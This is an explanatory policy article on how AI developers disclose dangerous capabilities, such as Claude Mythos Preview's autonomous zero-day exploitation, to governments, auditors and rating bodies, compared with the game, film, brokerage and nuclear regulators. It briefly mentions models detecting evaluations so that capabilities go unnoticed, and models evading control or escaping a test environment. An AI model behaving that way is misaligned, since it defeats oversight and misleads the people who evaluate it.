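# Disclosing dangerous AI capabilities to self-regulatory review and rating bodies

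## What is self-regulatory disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities?

In self-regulatory disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models tell outside reviewers what dangerous things those models can do, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies mostly have no legal duty to do this. Many of the reviewers work for bodies that the industry set up or pays for. The companies involved are the handful that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

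In early 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had to choose whom to tell about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, a decision that illustrates self-regulatory disclosure. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report that developers publish on a new model, staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. Tests then showed that the model could, on its own, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. The same skill can be used to repair software or to attack it.

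Anthropic gave different groups different information about the model. Maintainers of the affected software received bug reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that received the model for defensive work, along with more than 40 other organisations. An Anthropic official said in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) that the company told senior US officials about the model's full offensive and defensive abilities before any outside release. On 7 April, the public got a system card and a technical write-up, but no access to the model. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic said that its safety policy had not required it to hold the model back.

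### The basic terms

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI model that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if people lost control of the model. Mythos Preview's ability to break into computers is one example. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave others: letting a non-expert design and make a chemical or biological weapon, mass-producing disinformation tailored to each reader, and evading human control through deception. They conceded that nobody knows exactly where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous."

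A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do in a hazardous field. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) counted how often models could turn flaws in one version of the Firefox web browser into a working attack. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that such results were one of the main reasons for Mythos Preview's limited release.

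*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example with tools, better instructions or further training. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a sealed-off computer containing the target program and had it rank the program's files by how likely each was to contain a bug. They then set separate copies of the model to work on separate files, starting with the most likely, and had a final copy check the bug reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A tester with a budget for ten runs might well have reported that the model could not find the flaw, so an evaluation result means little without a description of the elicitation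 behind it.

A *safeguard* is a measure, such as a refusal or a filter, that stops users from reaching a capability the model has. In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms with the same underlying ability. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra blocks on high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant blocks lifted. Evaluators often want a version without safeguards because a test of the blocked model may measure only the safeguards.

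A *latent capability* is an ability that a released model has but does not show in ordinary use. The hacking skill that Fable 5's blocks hide is one example, though its developer knows about it. Abilities that the developer has missed are harder cases. Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and that techniques invented after release can raise the risk of a model already in use. Mythos Preview gives some support to the first warning, because Anthropic did not train it specifically to attack software, and Carlini and colleagues attributed its skill at doing so to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

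### Four kinds of disclosure

People use "disclosure" for four acts that have different audiences and different consequences.

| Act | Who receives the information | Who judges it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a report | Anyone | Each reader, from what the developer chose to print | Nothing automatic; customers, journalists or officials may react |
| Submitting to a rating body | The rating body | The body's staff, against a fixed scale | A public grade or label |
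| Opening the company to an auditor | The auditor, under a duty of confidence | The auditor, against the company's claims and outside standards | Findings for the company's leaders, often with a shorter public version |
| Notifying a government | One or more agencies, usually in confidence | Officials, if they have the skill and the access | Whatever the officials decide and have the power to do |

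A published report reaches the most people and is the most restricted in what it can include. When Carlini and colleagues wrote up Mythos Preview, over 99% of the software flaws it had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. They conceded that withholding these details made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, short digital fingerprints of the hidden documents, so that readers can later confirm that Anthropic held those documents in April. Readers can't check most omissions in developers' reports this way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

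A rating body reduces a long submission to something a buyer can understand quickly. In the United States, video game publishers send material to a ratings board before sale, and the board assigns an age label. The buyer sees only the label, and the reliability of any grade based on a maker's submission depends on how candid the maker was. Brundage and colleagues similarly rank audits by how far the reviewer has to take the company's word.

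Brundage and colleagues propose audits that rely less on trust. An auditor would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true and measure its practices against outside standards, with access to material such as model internals, governance records and staff interviews. This is broader than testing a single model, as external groups did with Mythos Preview before its launch. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the lowest, the top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. Financial ties between evaluators and companies are a further complication. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* pointed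 out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies.

Notifying a government informs a body with legal power, but it does not necessarily let officials examine the model. Anthropic's early briefings included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of US civilian networks. Two weeks after the public announcement, CISA still had no access to Mythos Preview, although some other agencies were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June, an official told Defense One (2026) that the White House had yet to set clear parameters for how CISA should use the model. Notification can also have large effects. Anthropic restricted the later Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a US government review, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release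 Testing* (2026).

The public learns little from a confidential notice. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups asked President Donald Trump to publish the voluntary framework that gives federal reviewers priority access to frontier systems. There is also a case for secrecy, since a full account of a dangerous capability can itself help an attacker. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers send the most sensitive details only to government, and perhaps only to some agencies, chosen for their ability to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and stay independent.

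### What "voluntary" can mean

Almost everyone in this field calls disclosure voluntary, and the word covers three quite different legal positions.

In some cases a company has no duty to disclose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had examined several of Anthropic's systems before release. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern inside the British government, Ticong reported, but no rule required Anthropic to explain it. Any later findings by the institute would come too late to change the safeguards before launch.

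In others the company has made a promise that carries no penalty. The model for these is the set of commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave the White House on 21 July 2023, and which the law firm behind Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) described as non-binding. The full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight pledges, of which four bear on dangerous capabilities:

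- Before major public releases, companies would test their models inside and outside the firm for risks that include help with weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to copy itself.
- They would "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments on dangerous or emergent capabilities and on attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum that they would set up or join.
- They would reward outsiders who found and reported weaknesses.
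- They would publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limits and the safety tests, with results on dangerous capabilities only so far as it was responsible to make them public.

The other pledges cover the security of unreleased models, labels for AI-made sound and images, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change. Pledges that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the company's current best, so they don't cover a weaker model that is dangerous in one area. The White House text sets no deadline for sharing information and no penalty for failing to share it. The companies meant the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has the same legal status.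 Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

A company that discloses voluntarily can still be held legally responsible for what it says. Under US consumer law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not any rule required the company to publish. A company that settles such a case with a regulator may sign a consent order, which binds its future conduct and carries penalties for breach. Contracts can also make a promise binding. Kolt and colleagues suggest a kind of bond, in which developers pay money before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

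### The basic problem

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else does, and it bears many of the consequences when bad news comes out. Kolt and colleagues write that a company might hesitate to report because rivals could learn its trade secrets, its reputation could suffer, the report could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and its competitors might stay quiet while it reports honestly. They add that a legal duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less thoroughly, since a company cannot be made to reveal what it never found out. They suggest a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability arising from its participation in the reporting scheme.

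Brundage and colleagues see the same conflict inside companies, where safety teams face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. They expect careful developers to lose out in the market because careless ones can make similar safety claims at lower cost.

Mythos Preview is a weak counterexample, even though Anthropic announced the hazard itself and kept the model off general sale. Skill at finding software flaws is also something customers want, and Anthropic planned to charge participants for the model once their free credits ran out. News that a model could help a novice make a pathogen would have far less commercial upside, so the incentive to keep quiet should be strongest for capabilities of that kind.

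Outside reviewers could narrow the gap in knowledge, but developers usually set their terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but that it got four, NPR reported. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

The developer's advantage is also limited because its own tests can miss things. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Even an honest developer can therefore file an incomplete disclosure.

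Researchers disagree about what follows from this. Anderljung and colleagues call industry self-regulation an important first step but think it unlikely to protect the public unless government has the power to set and enforce standards. Brundage and colleagues want government to have the final say over auditing standards but prefer that private auditors do the audits, partly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise and speed.

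### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 proposals

Three months after the July 2023 commitments, President Joe Biden made part of them mandatory with an executive order requiring developers of models above a certain computing threshold to report safety-test results to the federal government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Government summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025 kept the subject on the international agenda. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, by the count of Bengio and colleagues, who noted that most such efforts remained voluntary. Mythos Preview added pressure in the spring of 2026, when, according to Just Security, three more developers agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. In July Demis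 Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-backed standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) recounts. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The version the three companies are now planning would have no government oversight, people familiar with the plan said in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide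 coordination on safety standards, preferring that each company answer for its own products.

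## How do rating boards and self-regulators in other industries obtain disclosure?

Several private organisations already receive information that American companies might prefer to withhold. One is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Hassabis took as the model for an AI standards body. Others include one that rates video games, one that rates films, and one that reviews the safety of nuclear power plants. In each industry, pressure from outside the organisation makes it expensive for a company not to take part.

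### Video games

The video game industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994 to give games an age category, such as Teen or Mature, with short notes on content. According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher of a boxed game submits a questionnaire and a video before release. The questionnaire covers violence, sex, language, gambling and other relevant matters, including how much control the player has. The video shows typical play and must include the most extreme content. The publisher also has to disclose any material in the game that players can't reach but that bears on the rating. Patricia Vance, who became ESRB's president in 2002, told the Entertainment Software Association, the industry's trade group, that raters need to see the most extreme situations, what led to them and what happens just after.

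At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating. ESRB confirms the rating and sends it to the publisher, which can accept it or change the game and resubmit it. The raters cannot have ties to the industry, and ESRB keeps their names secret.

ESRB raters do not play games before rating them. According to ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this is because many games take upwards of 50 hours to play and what players see depends on how they behave. Ratings therefore rely on what publishers disclose, and most checking happens after release, when testers play many of the games and staff watch for public comments about undisclosed content. Both difficulties are worse for AI models, because there is no limit to what users can ask of them.

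For games sold only online, the developer fills in a questionnaire that generates the rating automatically. ESRB can use this lighter process because an online shop can correct a wrong label at once. Boxes that have already shipped are hard to relabel, so ESRB can fine publishers of boxed games up to $1 million for incomplete disclosure. It raised the maximum to that amount in 2006, the year a publisher settled federal charges over hidden content in a Grand Theft Auto game.

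A million dollars is small compared with the revenue of a hit game, so losing the means to sell the game is the more serious threat. The rating system is voluntary, but every console manufacturer and some shops and online stores require a rating. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Makers of “Grand Theft Auto” Settle FTC Charges* (2006) noted that most major US retailers would not sell an unrated game, and that some refused games rated Adults Only. A publisher that hides content therefore risks a new rating that leads stores to stop selling the game. Publishers also have a collective reason to support the board. According to Game Developer, people in the industry often say that the government might step in without a reputable ratings process.

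### Films

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, runs the US film rating system with the cinema owners' association. Its *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) require raters to watch the finished film before the board rates it. Raters must have a child between five and fifteen when they join and may have no other affiliation with the entertainment industry. Each rater fills in a preliminary ballot. The group then discusses the film and agrees on a rating, and each rater records which content led to that rating. The producer or distributor pays a fee that depends on the cost of the film and the company's income from distribution.

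Raters see the whole film, so a studio can hide very little from them. It could still show them one version and release another, and the rules deal mainly with that risk. The board may keep a copy of what it saw, and every copy released under the rating must be identical to it. If a distributor breaks the rules, the board can ask for the rating to be revoked, for rating of the distributor's other films to stop, or for the distributor to be suspended from the system for up to 90 days. After a revocation, the distributor must withdraw all rated copies from cinemas immediately. The heads of the industry's two trade associations decide these cases.

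The association's members must submit every film they intend for US cinemas. Other producers may submit theirs, and may reject the rating and release the film unrated. The label has force because of how other businesses treat it. Law Journal Newsletters (2011) reported that a film rated NC-17, which no one aged 17 or under may see, generally could not advertise on television before 10 p.m., and that some cinemas were reluctant to show it. The association also owns the rating symbols as registered marks and enforces limits on their use. The Classification and Rating Administration announced that Meta agreed in March 2026 to limit its references to "PG-13" for teenagers' Instagram accounts.

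An essay in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, proposes a version of this system for AI. It responds to two cases in which teenagers died by suicide after long use of AI companions, and to the differing state laws that followed. Developers would voluntarily submit their models for independent evaluation and receive a label such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". To prevent "certification theater", the essay argues that the criteria should be public, that a council including developers, state regulators, consumer advocates and academics should govern the body, and that state attorneys general should pursue companies that falsify or misrepresent a rating. The essay acknowledges that attorneys general would need data scientists and AI auditors to do this.

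Film-style rating labels suit AI companions for children much better than they suit dangerous capabilities. A film label works because the person who reads it, usually a parent, is choosing for the person at risk. When someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims had no say in choosing the model, and a label warning of its hacking ability might attract people who want to misuse it. A film board can also watch the whole film before rating it, but no evaluator can see everything a model might do. The games board is a closer comparison for dangerous capabilities because it relies on the maker's account and later checks.

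### Stockbrokers

American stockbrokers do not have the same freedom to decline. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, a firm registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, may not deal in securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association or trades solely on an exchange of which it is a member. For most firms the association is FINRA, and a new firm's SEC registration does not take effect until it has joined.

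FINRA's Rule 4530, *Reporting Requirements*, requires firms to report certain events without being asked, within 30 calendar days of when they knew or should have known of them. These events include a customer's written allegation of theft or forgery, an employee's felony indictment, and a finding by a court or regulator that the firm broke financial rules. Firms also send FINRA statistics on customer complaints every quarter.

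The FINRA clause most relevant to AI requires a firm to report when it concludes that it, or someone who works for it, has broken the rules. For the firm's own conduct, FINRA expects reports only of serious matters, such as a breach with widespread impact or a material failure of the firm's systems. The deadline runs from when the firm concluded, or "reasonably should have concluded", that a violation occurred. Kolt and colleagues worried that a duty to disclose test results might lead AI developers to test less. A "should have known" standard reduces the benefit of not testing, though applying it to AI would require agreement on which tests a careful developer ought to have run.

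FINRA can also demand information that a firm has not volunteered. Its Rule 8210 lets staff require information and sworn testimony, and inspect and copy a firm's books and records, for an investigation or examination. FINRA is not a government body and has no subpoena power, so it relies on this rule to compel disclosure. The penalty for refusing is usually a bar from the industry. According to FINRA, more than a third of the cases that ended with an individual barred in one two-year period involved breaches of this rule. In May 2026, FINRA barred a broker for failing to hand over information and documents it had requested (FINRA, 2026).

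FINRA's published *Sanctions Guidelines* recommend fining a small firm between $25,000 and $310,000 for failing to answer a request for information or answering it untruthfully. For larger firms, the range starts at $50,000 and has no upper limit. The guidelines recommend expelling the firm when aggravating factors predominate. For partial answers, the maximum recommended fine is $77,000 for a small firm and $200,000 for a larger one.

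Actual penalties for other disclosure failures can be modest. In January 2026 ThinkAdvisor reported a $20,000 fine for a firm that had wrongly answered "No" to a question about disciplinary history on a customer form. By ThinkAdvisor's later count, FINRA imposed ten fines of $1 million or more in 2025, down from fifteen in 2024. Compulsory reporting is also incomplete. In FINRA's *Regulatory Events Reporting*, examiners describe brokers who failed to tell their own compliance departments about complaints and court judgments because they did not know they had to.

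The SEC supervises FINRA and can overrule it. When a broker named Reifler refused to answer some questions in two interviews, FINRA barred him. The SEC upheld the finding that he had broken the rule but sent the bar back for reconsideration, because FINRA had treated a partial refusal as a complete failure to testify. The SEC can also suspend or revoke a firm's registration if the firm wilfully makes false statements or omits required material facts in the reports it must file with regulators.

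### Nuclear power

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and they fund it. Unlike ESRB, to which publishers submit files, INPO sends a team to the plant to watch the staff at work and question them. The team includes experienced people from other utilities. INPO then rates the plant and reports to the utility's management. The public sees neither the report nor the rating.

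The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has partial access to the institute's evaluation reports. In a clause on plants under construction, reproduced in Law Insider's *INPO Activities Sample Clauses*, the institute "expects its members" (the utilities) to let NRC inspectors read the reports on site, but does not guarantee it. NRC managers can also read them at the institute's offices in Atlanta. Another agreement, listed by the NRC (2024), protects proprietary documents that the two bodies exchange, as far as the law allows.

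In 1991 Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined whether this closeness had led the NRC to rely on the institute's evaluations in place of its own inspections, and found no evidence that it had. The NRC also publishes its own ratings. In letters to plant owners in the spring of 2012, the NRC (2012) judged that 99 of 104 reactors were performing at a high level on a five-level scale. The utilities thus get frank criticism in private from people who run similar plants, and the public gets a separate assessment from officials with legal powers.

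The usual explanation for why utilities take private ratings seriously is insurance. The insurance rating firm A.M. Best noted in *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020) that one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, underwrites essentially all property cover for US nuclear utilities. A plant that displeases that insurer has almost no alternative. The evidence here that ratings directly affect premiums is thin. A user of NukeWorker, a forum for plant workers, wrote in 2012 that a good INPO rating keeps insurance rates lower and reduces pressure from regulators. This is one worker's view, given without figures, but it fits the structure of the market.

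The institute has no scale of fines like FINRA's. A utility that misled the visiting team would risk getting a worse rating later and losing standing among its peers, and it would still face federal inspectors.

| | Video games (ESRB) | Films | Stockbrokers (FINRA) | Nuclear plants (INPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company hands over | Questionnaire and video of the most extreme content; questionnaire only for online games | The finished film | Reports of listed events within 30 days; documents and testimony on demand | Access to the plant and its staff |
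| Who checks | At least three raters, then testers after release | Parents who watch the whole film | FINRA examiners, under SEC supervision | Institute staff and people from other utilities |
| What makes companies take part | Console makers and shops | Membership rules for big studios; cinemas and advertisers for others | Federal law | Fellow utilities, a dominant insurer and the NRC |
| Cost of false or incomplete disclosure | Fine of up to $1 million, corrected rating | Loss of rating, suspension for up to 90 days | Fines, suspension, expulsion, a bar for individuals | Poorer rating and loss of standing; no fines |
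| Who sees the result | Buyers | Buyers | FINRA and the SEC, with formal penalties public | The utility and, in part, the NRC |

### Which of these levers exist for AI?

The AI industry has only the beginnings of a gatekeeper. Cloud providers and app stores could refuse to carry a model that no outside body had reviewed, as console makers refuse unrated games. Some app stores, including Google's and Microsoft's, already use the automated age-rating questionnaire, so a chatbot app can carry an age label, but that process does not test whether the model can write a working cyberattack. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would also be enforcing the requirement on their own models, as console makers do with their own games. A gatekeeper could not control a model whose files anyone can download and run.

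FINRA can demand documents because, by law, a firm that leaves it has to stop selling securities to the public. No US law makes a frontier developer join a review body, and the one that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would have no equivalent of the SEC overseeing it. A developer could therefore resign from a voluntary AI body rather than answer an awkward request, and carry on selling its models.

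AI has no insurer in Nuclear Electric's position either. Insurers ask hard questions when they expect to pay for accidents, so their influence depends on how far the law makes developers liable for harm. If courts or legislatures shield developers, insurers have less to insure and less reason to examine a model. Too much uncertainty about liability can also make insurance hard to get. According to Dean Ball, the growth of product liability by the 1980s left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all.

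A public label is the easiest incentive for disclosure to create, but probably the weakest for dangerous capabilities. Companies can sell AI models without one. Business customers might well consider a security grade, because their own systems would be exposed. Consumers are much less likely to give up a useful assistant because it scored badly on biological weapons, since the danger falls almost entirely on other people.

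### Private bodies licensed by government

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using liability law to supply the missing pressure. Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI, wants a legislature to create a commission that licenses private standards bodies, preferably several. A developer could choose one, meet its published safety and security standards, and submit to an annual audit. In return, it would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) over customers' misuse of its models. For example, a bank robbed by someone using a certified model could not sue the developer for negligence.

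The protection would not cover a developer whose conduct was reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, so a company that hid a dangerous capability from the certifier could lose it. Nor would it block claims under consumer-protection and other statutes, or claims over harm from the company's own use of a model, for example if one escaped from a test environment and began defrauding people. The certifier would examine the whole company, including models it used only internally, because Ball thinks models change too quickly to be the unit of regulation.

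Ball's case for private bodies begins with the weaknesses of a single government regulator. Frontier companies would know more than the regulator and could shape its rules. Every profession that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, could lobby the same agency for restrictions. Agencies are also slow to adopt new technology, and Congress may underfund them. Ball cites the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has been short of funds despite bipartisan support for the controls.

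Ball thinks companies will share sensitive findings more freely with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use them for enforcement, or pass them to another agency that would. The nuclear institute lends this some support, since its reviews are confidential. FINRA is evidence against it, since its members report their own violations, as they are required to, to a body that can fine them. An intermediary could also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors exchanging findings directly.

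If certifiers compete, developers may flock to the most lenient. To prevent this, Ball proposes that if a lax certifier overlooks a problem at one company and serious harm follows, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and every company it certified loses protection. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct. But because there are only a handful of frontier developers, one revocation could expose half the industry to lawsuits at once, so officials might look for reasons not to revoke a licence.

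*Liability for Misuse of Models*, a response to the proposal, accepts a market in regulators for the sake of argument and looks for ways to make it work. It points out that FINRA, which Ball had cited as a successful private standards body, essentially has a monopoly, so its record is weak evidence of how competing certifiers would perform. Asked for a better example, Ball offered the London Stock Exchange's Alternative Investment Market. Companies listed there must engage a private "nominated adviser", which confirms that they meet the admission rules, monitors them and notifies the exchange of breaches. The advisers compete for clients, as Ball's certifiers would.

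The main criticism is that a certifier has too little to lose, because revocation would cost it future income, which is easy to discount against fees today. The response proposes that certifiers deposit capital that they could forfeit and that could compensate victims. It would also restore developers' liability for damage above a fixed threshold. Ball treats such a threshold as optional and gives $500 million as an example. The response calls it essential and suggests starting at two or three times $23.8 million, the median among US verdicts of more than $10 million, with compulsory insurance for developers. Insurers would then have a financial reason to examine the test results, which would bring back some of the pressure that a complete safe harbour removes.

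Ball also acknowledges that the people best able to run a certifier would often come from the companies it certifies and might still own shares in them. The suggested remedies are compulsory divestment, a ban on recent industry employees serving on certifiers' boards, and a cap on the proportion of staff with an industry background. The ESRB and the film board avoid this problem by excluding anyone with industry ties. But rating a film takes no rare expertise, and a rule that strict would leave an AI certifier short of people who know how to test a frontier model.

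The response also asks that certifiers publish their testing methods and results, and that outsiders get a chance to test models before or at release. Ball's proposal would permit this but does not require it. Publication would make a lenient certifier easier to spot. But full results could include details of unpatched software flaws like those Carlini and colleagues held back, so for the most dangerous capabilities the requirement would have to cover only methods and summary findings.

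## Which bodies can AI developers disclose to today?

As of December 2026, an American developer can report a dangerous capability to a confidential federal review, an auditor it hires itself, an industry forum or a private evaluator. No federal law requires it to use any of these channels, although some states have begun to require reports. Congress has not created a commission like the one Ball proposes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning a standards authority, and a bill before the House of Representatives would establish licensed verifiers, but neither exists yet.

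### Federal review before release

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave federal officials 60 days to build a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for sharing models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

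Under the framework, a developer can ask officials whether a model still in development qualifies, then give the government access to it under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also help officials choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The section rules out any mandatory licence for new models.

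Under the order, government access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press accounts, such as Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, often describe a review before public release, which could come much later. By the order's wording, the access period for Mythos Preview would have ended when the Glasswing partners received it, even though Anthropic was keeping the model from the public.

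The order's tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but had average hacking skills would not qualify for review. Yet developers have the least commercial reason to disclose biological capabilities.

A developer may also learn little from taking part, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, noted that the order sets no deadlines for the government to respond, and that a company can do little to challenge a designation when the record is classified and the standard is undefined.

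Software flaws that a model finds have a separate route. The order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, that confirms software vulnerabilities and prioritizes them for patching. A developer can therefore report many bugs there without describing the model that found them.

Officials finished the framework in early August and discussed it with leading developers at the White House on August 4, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes its contents based on people who knew of the briefing and on other reports. The framework covers closed models (those whose files the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and present a national security risk. According to one of Nolan's sources, officials have not clearly defined either of the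 last two conditions. Companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they will launch, and officials from several parts of the administration share the review.

Submitting a nearly finished model lets testers see roughly what users will get, but it leaves the developer at most 30 days to fix whatever they find. Another reported term, which could matter more, keeps the model in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed access logs and limited use by the company's own employees. Developers often use new models internally before anyone outside has seen them, and Nolan observed that many earlier governance proposals had not addressed this.

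The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. These include the releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most.

The public cannot tell how well any of this works. The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model only because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so. He called the process "productive".

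### How voluntary is the federal review?

The order sets no penalty for not taking part, but the administration has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which Altman announced as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

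The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, concludes that the United States now effectively has a licensing system. The sequence of events supports that reading, but the reason for the controls on Anthropic is less clear. The think tank concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. It also describes a legal fight between Anthropic and the Defense Department that began in February, so the controls could have been a response to real danger, a punishment, or both.

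Developers have little guidance on how officials will treat them if they are candid. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview before any outside release, and it was the company whose models the government restricted. A rival might conclude that it should tell officials everything early and ask permission, or it might equally decide to play down its next model's capabilities as far as it can defend.

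The government can also influence developers through its spending. Tillipman (2026) argued in the legal publication Lawfare that federal procurement can impose the licensing mandate that the June order disclaims. For example, an agency could refuse to buy from a developer that had skipped the review. That would matter less to a company with few government customers.

### The Accord and its deadlines

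The White House Accord on Super Intelligence approaches disclosure from inside the company. Each signatory promises four layers of control, in the text that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
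2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer covers more hazards than the June order's tests because it includes biology and chemistry. But the information goes no further than the company's board. None of the four commitments requires a signatory to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government. The Accord therefore requires less disclosure than the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised public reports on significant new models.

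The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the Accord, it assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they ran as designed. The auditor would not necessarily test what a model can do, which matters most for a dangerous capability.

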